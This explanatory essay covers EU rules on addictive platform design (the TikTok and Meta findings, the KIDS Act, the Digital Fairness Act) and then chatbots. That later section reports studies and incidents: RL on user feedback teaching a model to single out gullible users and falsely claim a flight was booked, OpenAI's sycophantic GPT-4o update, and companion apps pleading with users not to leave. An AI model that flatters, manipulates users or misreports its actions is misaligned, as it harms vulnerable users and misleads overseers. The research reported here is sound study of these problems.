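TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means, according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). The company can read the Commission's file and reply in writing before any decision. The maximum fine is six per cent of turnover, so it depends on whose turnover counts. Negreiro and Anaç estimate TikTok's at more than €30 billion, which would put the limit at about €1.8 billion. Stokel-Walker uses the turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company,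 which reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025. That would put the limit at about $11 billion.

### Rabbit holes on the For You feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission added a preliminary finding about what TikTok recommends. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objected that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed supplies, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. It calls this a rabbit hole. The studies that found little sign of YouTube pushing people towards extremism do not address this complaint, because the Commission is concerned about repetition, such as forty videos about break-ups in an evening, which may be harmful even if one would be harmless.

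TikTok had identified this risk itself. In its 2025 risk report, which Isola (2026) examines in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, TikTok calls the problem "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeated viewing can harm wellbeing even when every video follows its rules. But TikTok rated the risk only as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use and dangerous challenges. It rated that category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

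TikTok's main safeguard is software that breaks up runs of similar videos on sensitive themes, but the company does not say how much repetition the software allows. As evidence for the lower rating, it reports how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that these removal figures measure something else. Suppose a teenager watches 200 videos in an evening and 60 are about loneliness, all within the rules. If the software works well, it might reduce the 60 to 15. TikTok would remove none of these videos whether or not the software worked, so its removal figures would be the same.

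TikTok also judges its user tools by how many people adopt them, without showing whether those users then see fewer such videos. Google's figures for its app timers had a similar weakness. A better test would switch the software off for a random group of adults and measure each person's longest run of videos on one sensitive theme.

### Facebook and Instagram

The Commission had published similar findings against Meta on 10 July 2026, after an investigation lasting more than two years. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), it named the same four features and again found that Meta had not properly assessed them. It accused Meta of disregarding information about minors' use at night, and about how optimising formats such as short videos and stories could lead to compulsive use. Teenagers can easily dismiss Meta's time-management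 tools, including those it turns on for them by default. The Commission also saw little value in Meta's wellbeing tips and links to mental health resources, which are on a separate "safety centre" page.

Some of the demands on Meta are more specific than those on TikTok. The Commission wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default on both services for users of all ages. Meta has the same right as TikTok to inspect the file and reply in writing. It has since agreed, in its August settlement with American states, to daily limits for teenagers that only a parent can lift. Meta would find it hard to argue that such limits are impossible in Europe, though the Commission may still object that they depend on parents.

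The Commission also wants Meta to make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented", without saying by how much. Suppose the system gives each video a score between 0 and 1 for predicted viewing and another for the chance that the person will later be glad to have watched it. It then combines them, giving the second score a weight *w*:

score = (1 − *w*) × predicted viewing + *w* × predicted satisfaction

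| Invented video | Predicted viewing | Predicted satisfaction | Score if *w* = 0 | Score if *w* = 0.1 | Score if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliffhanger clip | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Woodwork lesson | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

If Meta raises *w* from 0 to 0.1, its system becomes less engagement-oriented, but users still see the cliffhanger first until *w* passes 0.375. A regulator that wants people to notice a difference would have to require a result, such as less use after midnight, and then check it with an experiment.

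### Whether the law is clear enough

Julian Morgan argues in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that a court may reject the Commission's findings. Under European law, an authority can punish a company only for breaking a rule clear enough for the company to know what it had to do. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA mention the design of a service and its recommender system, but not autoplay or infinite scroll. Meta can argue that nobody could have read "assess and mitigate systemic risks" and concluded that autoplay must be off by default. The DSA lets the Commission issue guidelines on particular risks after public consultation, and Morgan thinks it should have issued them for addictive design before accusing any company.

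This objection is serious but not decisive. EU competition law forbids "abuse" of a dominant position in equally general terms, and the EU's courts have upheld large fines under it, including one of €2.4 billion against Google in 2024. The 2025 guidelines on minors also gave platforms some warning about defaults, at least for younger users. The Commission has a stronger case when it accuses the companies of failing to study night-time use than when it demands a particular setting for adults, because any large company could have foreseen that an assessment of risks to wellbeing should cover sleep.

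Morgan suspects that the Commission cares more about bargaining than about winning in court. In its case against X, the final decision came about seventeen months after the preliminary findings. At the same pace, TikTok would receive a decision on addictive design in July 2027 and Meta in December 2027, and appeals could add years. To avoid this, a company can offer binding commitments. TikTok did so in 2024, when it permanently withdrew from the EU a scheme that rewarded people with points for watching videos. Morgan worries that such bargaining happens mostly in private, so the public can't judge what the Commission gave up. Still, a settlement could change the feed years before a judgment would.

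### The KIDS Act

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen blamed risks to children on "business models that treat our children’s attention as a commodity", Malay Mail (2026) reported in May. The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create duties.

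Article 9 of the KIDS Act would forbid companies to give a social media or video platform any design that is meant to make minors use it compulsively or too much, or that is "likely" to do so. Galissaire lists the features it identifies:

- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications that aim to pull minors back to the service
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- mechanisms that press users to return regularly or lose a benefit, as streaks do

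The word "likely" matters because many designers have said they never meant to hook anyone. A company could not defend a streak by showing that its staff only wanted to make the app more fun. It could perhaps keep an endless feed if the feed paused often enough, which would lead to arguments over what counts as a meaningful break. "Excessive" will cause similar arguments. Negreiro and Anaç use the term for more than three hours a day on online platforms. By that standard, a teenager who spends four hours learning guitar from videos is using them excessively, while one who loses an hour of sleep every night to a feed may not be.

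The proposal reverses the burden of proof. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that very large platforms would have to show that their services are safe by design, submit compliance plans and have independent auditors examine new products. The Commission would have to finish investigations within 90 days. It took almost two years to reach even preliminary findings against TikTok, so the deadline looks ambitious unless the auditors do much of the investigating. Fines could again reach 6 per cent of turnover.

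Age limits received more attention. Children under 13 could not open their own accounts, those aged 13 and 14 could have only a limited account supervised by a parent, and older teenagers could join without permission. This gives parents a large role, although the Commission dismissed parental controls as too demanding the same year. Agustín Reyna, director of the consumer organisation BEUC, warned that age verification is no "silver bullet" and raises privacy problems. CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, said the data collected would attract criminals. In Australia, which already has a social media ban for children, the regulator found that teenagers were getting round it fairly easily.

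The age checks would also affect adults. Galissaire explains that the design rules apply unless a company has established that the user is over 18. Adults who refuse an age check would therefore get the feed meant for minors, which includes breaks and doesn't pressure users to keep up a streak.

### Article 17 and the off switch

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would protect adults as well. It would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices that, in the words of the Commission's explanatory memorandum, "pre-dated the data and attention economy". The directive protects people's "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy something, which is hard to apply to a free video app that people can watch all evening without buying anything. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise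 of Consumer Protection* that the new text resolves this by treating the decision to continue using a service as transactional. Companies would then be barred from unfairly distorting a user's decision to watch another video.

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. Companies could keep these features but would have to give people an accessible and effective way to turn them off. Failing to do so would automatically count as unfair, like any other breach of the proposal's digital rules. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for infringements across much of the EU. The rules would apply twelve months after the law takes effect.

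| | Digital Services Act | KIDS Act | Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Proposed September 2026 | Proposed November 2026 |
| Whom the design rules protect | Users of very large platforms | Minors, and adults who have not established their age | Consumers of any age |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | Companies must reduce the risks; the Commission wants both off by default on Facebook and Instagram | No autoplay or endless feed without meaningful breaks | An off switch |

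The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default for everyone. It rejected this in its impact assessment, partly because it could disrupt business models and make services less pleasant to use, Domínguez de Olazábal reports. The Commission had favoured letting users turn them off from early on. In early 2025 Maria-Myrto Kanellopoulou, who heads its consumer law unit, described a way "to turn off such addictive design features" as a real possibility, though the Commission was also considering disabling them by default, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, described the final proposal as "more choice and control for consumers". Critics said that the Commission "chose to bow to the tech bros", according to The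 Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026).

In July, the Commission told Meta to turn autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, and four months later it declined to propose the same rule for everyone. The two positions are compatible because the demand on Meta follows an investigation of two huge services, whereas the Digital Fairness Act would also apply to streaming services, shops and booking sites that nobody has investigated. But Meta's lawyers will certainly point out that the Commission rejected a general off-by-default rule because of its cost to businesses and consumers.

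### Who should have to change the setting

Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the off switch leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies design, test and profit from. She compares it to cookie banners, saying companies made them hard to navigate and then complained that privacy law had ruined the web. In the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off by default. These respondents volunteered their views and already favoured regulation, so the figure does not show what most Europeans want.

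Few people change settings of any kind, so the default largely decides what happens. Take 1,000 users of a video app, of whom 600 like autoplay and 400 would rather be without it, and suppose that one in ten of those with the wrong setting ever changes it. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Users who find the setting and change it | Users left with a setting they don't want |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay on, with an off switch | 40 | 360 |
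| Autoplay off, with an on switch | 60 | 540 |

Counted this way, the Commission's choice leaves fewer people dissatisfied. But the two mistakes are not equally harmful. Someone who wants autoplay and doesn't have it must tap the screen for the next video, while someone who gets it unwillingly may lose an hour of sleep. The company will also readily tell the 540 how to turn autoplay on if it is off by default, but it gains nothing by telling the 360 how to turn it off if it is on by default.

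That incentive also produced cookie banners. European law already requires most tracking cookies to stay off until a person agrees, so companies use banners to ask people to turn them on. If autoplay were off by default, video apps might ask people every evening to turn it on. The comparison with cookies is therefore at least as strong an argument against Domínguez de Olazábal's preferred rule as against the Commission's.

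Other parts of the proposal could prevent this. It would ban ten dark patterns, including repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision and making it deliberately complicated to refuse. Article 29 would also ban any interface design that undermines compliance with the digital rules, which should make it risky for companies to hide the off switch in a settings menu. With those bans in place, there is a fairly strong case for having autoplay off by default, because users could turn it back on with a single tap and the company could ask them only once. The case is weaker for a streak in a language course, which many learners want and might never discover if it were off.

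Companies could also ask every new user whether to turn these features on, with neither answer selected in advance. People would not have to find a setting, and the Commission would learn how many want the features. New users may not foresee how hard it will be to stop, but participants in the Phone Dashboard experiment predicted their own use fairly well.

A switch may also create a legal problem. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that companies will use it as a defence whenever someone accuses them of manipulation. An app that falsely warns users that a friend will be hurt if their streak ends is deceiving them, even if it lets them turn streaks off. She wants the text to make clear that the general ban on manipulative design still applies when an app offers a switch.

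### Vague words and overlapping laws

Commentators disagree about the proposed wording on vulnerable people. The 2005 directive gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The new text would add any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal stresses that exhaustion or loneliness can change how a person responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can detect and adapt to such moments. Someone who is merely tired at one in the morning might not meet the new standard, even though autoplay is hardest to resist then.

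Albert and colleagues trace manipulative and addictive design to the incentives of businesses that depend on engagement, and they want the Digital Fairness Act to cover the full range of such practices. Media trade groups, worried by that breadth, told the Commission in April 2026 that autoplay is not inherently harmful and that the law could penalise low-risk companies for using it, according to MLex's *EU’s digital fairness law could disproportionately hit media, trade groups say* (2026). A broadcaster playing the next episode of a drama is indeed unlikely to cause a health crisis, but Netflix users watched less when researchers turned off autoplay, so the feature can keep people watching professional television too. Article 17 would in any case require only a switch for autoplay, which Netflix already has.

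Apple, Google and TikTok each told the Commission that existing EU law already deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. For TikTok, keeping existing law means keeping the risk-assessment system under which the Commission has accused it. The company can consistently argue that the DSA covers addictive design and that it has complied. But if it won in court by showing that Articles 34 and 35 are too vague to require any particular change, lawmakers would have a good reason to pass a law that names the features.

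Companies, lawyers and regulators also disagree about what to call these features. TikTok's risk report uses "extended use", a neutral phrase that leaves open whether anyone wanted to stop. *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* (2026), from the law firm Slaughter and May, puts "addictive design" in quotation marks as the Commission's term and otherwise uses "persuasive design techniques". "Persuasive" describes a feature's purpose and applies equally to a reminder to take medicine, while "addictive" implies a harm that regulators would otherwise have to demonstrate. The wording of Article 9, "likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use", is more useful than either label because a company can test whether a feature has that effect.

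The complaint about overlap is stronger. If a 16-year-old in Madrid can't get away from Instagram's autoplay, the Commission could treat the feature as a systemic risk under the DSA, addictive design under the KIDS Act or an unfair practice under the Digital Fairness Act. Galissaire notes that the KIDS Act calls on the authorities to coordinate, but a company could still contest three separate definitions.

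Parliament may want stricter rules than the Commission has proposed. In November 2025 it adopted a resolution on protecting minors online by 483 votes to 82, with 86 abstentions (European Parliament, *Protection of minors online*, 2025). The committee that prepared it had called for a default ban on the most harmful addictive practices, but only for minors. Adults would still depend on the off switch, unless Parliament revives the option the Commission rejected.

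## The same warning applied to AI chatbots

Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act lists some interactions with AI alongside autoplay and streaks. Harris (2017), in *A More Ergonomic Relationship with Tech*, compared social media to a runaway AI years before most people had used a chatbot. He answered the common claim that people could always pull the plug on such a system by saying that turning off Facebook was physically possible too, but the consequences kept anyone from doing it. He thought that telling people to be more mindful with their phones was like telling someone who keeps losing at chess to manage their relationship to the game. He wanted to put the AI "on the same side of the table as us".

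The comparison exaggerates how far out of control the software was. Facebook's managers changed the goal of its ranking in 2018 and later set the angry reaction to zero, and nothing in the system prevented them from doing so. They hesitated because of the effect on their metrics. Harris partly allowed for this by describing corporations themselves as robots that maximise profit.

In March 2023 Harris and Raskin gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma", which the Center for Humane Technology put online. They described the ranking of feeds as humanity's "first contact" with AI and language models as the second. They predicted that companies that had raced for attention would now race for intimacy. The talk also claimed that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. That figure came from a 2022 survey question that fewer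 than 200 people answered and that also covered outcomes short of extinction. The prediction about intimacy was also speculative, but researchers have since been able to test parts of it.

### How a model can learn to flatter

A language model first learns to predict text. Companies then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses, each response is scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores may come from paid raters, from a check on whether an answer is correct, or from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks. If users tend to approve of replies that agree with them, training on their clicks will make the model more agreeable, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

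A company can also reward a model for keeping people talking. Researchers at Chai, a companion app, reported in 2023 that they had trained a model on users' behaviour to pick the more engaging replies, and that average conversations became up to 70 per cent longer.

Most people may dislike being flattered, but that does not remove the incentive. Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot that they want to quit their jobs in a rage. Honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 60 per cent of them. Encouragement gets one from 90 per cent of a susceptible group of 20, but from only 30 per cent of everyone else. (The figures are invented.)

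| What the chatbot does | Thumbs-up from 20 susceptible users | Thumbs-up from 980 others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 12 | 588 | 600 |
| Encourages everyone | 18 | 294 | 312 |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 18 | 588 | 606 |

If the model can tell the two groups apart, it gets the most approval by encouraging only the people who are easiest to lead astray. The company would see approval rise from 60 to 60.6 per cent and could easily mistake that for an improvement.

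Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training can produce this behaviour. They started with a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and trained it further on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When only 2 per cent of them would reward encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. It scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

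Two obvious remedies did not work reliably. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings but backfired in one where a flight-booking tool kept failing. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model had learned to falsely claim that it had booked the flight. With the filter, the model stopped making that claim but began talking users out of the trip.

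The study used only simulated users, whose descriptions often made their gullibility plain, although Williams and colleagues report that the results held without explicit clues. The experiment is good evidence that training on users' approval can lead a model to single people out, but it does not show how often commercial chatbots do so, because companies combine approval with other signals.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

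In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, because it flattered people too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

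The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. As with the weights in Facebook's formula, the relative strength of the signals determined what the system favoured. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the new signal cannot fully account for the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the company's leaders had been receiving puzzling e-mails since March, before the update, from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT.

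Before OpenAI released the update, several expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy, and an A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. OpenAI released the update because of that result and later called this "the wrong call". Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises the same reporting, says the company overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The accounts are compatible, because OpenAI says its A/B tests measure usage patterns as well as ratings.

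*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Facebook's two-year clickbait test had shown the same danger. OpenAI also promised that poor behaviour could now block a release even when the A/B tests looked good. But it published no figures for how much more the model had flattered people or how much longer they had spent using it, so the episode is stronger evidence about flattery than about compulsive use.

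The users studied in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) often complained that ChatGPT's flattery wasted time and made its answers less credible. Some, however, said they had come to depend on the model's validation, and a few compared this to addiction.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, provide more direct evidence of chatbots pressing users to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, saying goodbye after four exchanges, 200 times in each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving, such as pleading or hinting at a secret. The rate ranged from 13.5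 per cent in Chai to 59 per cent in PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, which presents itself as a "wellness buddy", never used such tactics.

The researchers then tested the tactics with about 1,160 adults, who talked to a specially built chatbot for fifteen minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, other people read one of these replies, or a plainer neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

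| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

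All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply. The hint worked best because it made people curious, and it did not make them any keener to quit the app. A company that learned from its customers' reactions might therefore stop grabbing people by the arm but would have little reason to drop the hint. In a further experiment, people who received the hint stayed longer than those who received a neutral reply but did not enjoy the prospect of continuing any more than they did. Harris complained about this kind of gap between use and enjoyment.

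Although the effect is large as a multiple, the hint kept people for only about 80 seconds longer, and many of them may just have asked what the chatbot was hinting at. Nobody tested whether the trick still works after repeated use. It also works only when the user says goodbye. In the three sets of conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, only 12 to 23 per cent included a goodbye, though the share was higher in long conversations.

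The audit cannot show that the companies designed these replies to keep people talking. Users write many of the characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, so a boyfriend character may be possessive because a user wanted him that way. Chai, which had trained its model to produce longer conversations, had the lowest rate of the five. The researchers excluded general assistants such as ChatGPT, so the 37.4 per cent figure does not apply to them.

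### Three weeks of agreement

More recent experiments have examined the effects of repeated conversations with an agreeable chatbot. The longest test in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) involved 1,364 Americans. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, while a control group had no chatbot.

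People assigned to the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations than those assigned to the neutral one. They also felt more understood as the weeks passed, even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. They spent just as much time with other people but were less satisfied with that contact, rating it 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small and the experiment lasted only three weeks, but the result is consistent with Harris and Raskin's warning about intimacy.

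This trial could not show whether flattery makes people use a chatbot more, because the researchers told participants when to talk. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic chatbot, mainly because they found it easy to talk to and felt understood. A company that makes its chatbot less agreeable could therefore lose users to a rival, the same trap Harris described for feeds. The other 45 per cent preferred a neutral or challenging chatbot, so there is also a market for those.

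*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a study in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, some about personal subjects and others about impersonal ones. It found that emotional support from AI was better only when people had chosen it, but that it shifted their preferences even when they had not. That would be a concern if an app steered people towards personal subjects they had not meant to raise.

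Evidence from the most troubled users is harder to interpret. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient also preceded longer conversations. People in love tend to keep talking, so the logs do not prove that the romantic messages prolonged the conversations. Still, training a chatbot to lengthen conversations might make it express romantic interest more often.

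### What the companies say, and what earns money

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) stated that "our goal isn't to hold your attention". The company said that spending less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that it had worked, and it introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. But it also said that it tracks whether people return each day, week or month, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. Expedia called the same behavior compulsion. Someone may come back every day because the answers are good or because nobody else agrees with them so readily, and either way they are counted as a returning user.

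Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, goes into more detail. It says that Claude should be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is, and should avoid flattery and encouraging people to rely on it too much. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". A programmer may be happy never to learn how a piece of code works, but someone who depends on Claude for emotional support may need other sources of support too. This puts stated preferences ahead of revealed ones, as Kleinberg and his co-authors would recommend. However, the document describes Anthropic's aims, and only tests of Claude's behaviour can show whether the company achieves them. Other businesses can also build products on Claude and give it a persona, within Anthropic's limits, and some may earn more when people talk to it for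 longer.

How a company charges affects how much it gains from long conversations. In a made-up example, a subscriber pays $20 a month and each reply costs the company one cent. The company keeps $17 after 300 replies, but only $5 after 1,500. It benefits if the subscriber renews, but earns less the more they write. If the company instead shows a free user advertisements worth three cents a reply, it earns two cents on each reply. Feeds have less of this conflict because showing one more post costs almost nothing.

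In early 2026 OpenAI began putting advertisements in ChatGPT's free version and its cheaper Go plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the company promises that ads do not influence the answers and says people on the free version can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day. That promise covers what ChatGPT recommends, but a chatbot whose answers are free of sponsors' influence could still end each one with a question that invites another message.

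Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on safety policies and pricing at OpenAI for two years, resigned over the advertisements that February. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that she was worried about what advertising would do to a company that holds an unprecedented "archive of human candor", though she did not object to advertising itself. In her essay, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made*, she recalled that Facebook had gradually abandoned its early promises to users under pressure from advertising. She added that OpenAI reportedly already optimised for daily active users, "likely" by making the model more flattering. Hitzig is a good witness to the pressures inside the company, but on this last point she relied on other people's reports and her own inference.

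Even among companion apps, those with advertisements are not consistently more manipulative than those without. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements when De Freitas and his colleagues audited them. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of emotional farewells, and Chai had the lowest. Replika carried no advertisements but used such tactics in 31 per cent of its replies.

### Where a chatbot differs from a feed

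OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* argues that "AI isn't a social media platform" because people use it as a tool and can adapt it to their needs. This fairly describes someone who asks for a recipe and leaves. A feed has no task to finish, and its next item arrives without anyone asking for it. A chatbot normally waits for the user to type, so people have a natural place to stop after every reply. Some chatbots can also complete a task while the user does something else.

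Leaving a chatbot also differs from leaving social media. The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study stayed on TikTok and Instagram largely because their friends were there. A person can give up a chatbot without being left out by friends, but someone who confides in it loses what they experience as a relationship. De Freitas and his co-authors note that some users reacted with something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play.

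In other ways a chatbot can be more persuasive than a feed. It writes a new reply for one person, using what that person has just confided, while a feed can only choose among existing posts. Unlike a feed, it can also answer in words when the user tries to leave. The analogy with feeds is therefore strongest for companion apps, which sell a relationship, and weaker for an assistant used for work, though many people use the same assistant for both work and companionship. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI acknowledged that people were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier.

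### Lawsuits over chatbots

The Center for Humane Technology gave technical advice to lawyers in some of the first cases against chatbot companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. She alleged that the company had designed the app to make children dependent on it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Character.AI later stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations. Garcia had also sued Google, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what had caused the boy's death.

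In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, a general assistant. OpenAI denied responsibility. Much of the complaint was about what the chatbot said rather than how long it kept him talking. The two are connected, however, because the chatbot's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged that month.

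Section 230 may help these companies less than it helped Meta, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own software rather than from other users. Plaintiffs therefore have less need to separate the design from the content. They still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to a death, which is difficult when a teenager had other troubles.

### Rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, was among the first laws written for companion chatbots. It applies to systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, a definition that may include some general assistants. Companies must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least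 every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. This requirement closely reflected Harris's complaint about variable rewards, but legislators removed it before passing the law. The reminder that remained in the law appears only after three hours, and it resembles TikTok's, which had little effect.

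The European proposals go further for children. The KIDS Act would switch off AI companions for minors by default, according to *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026). Adults would mostly have to rely on the off switch in the Digital Fairness Act.

An off switch is harder to imagine for a chatbot than for autoplay. A company could let people turn off unprompted messages, or the questions at the end of replies. But training can spread flattery through everything the model writes, so there is no separate feature to turn off, and a regulator would have to test the replies themselves. It could repeat De Freitas and his colleagues' audit fairly easily by saying goodbye to each app a few hundred times and counting the pleas to stay. Sycophancy would take more work to find, since the models that Williams and his co-authors trained behaved well with nearly everyone.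 Testers would have to pose as the few people most likely to reward it.
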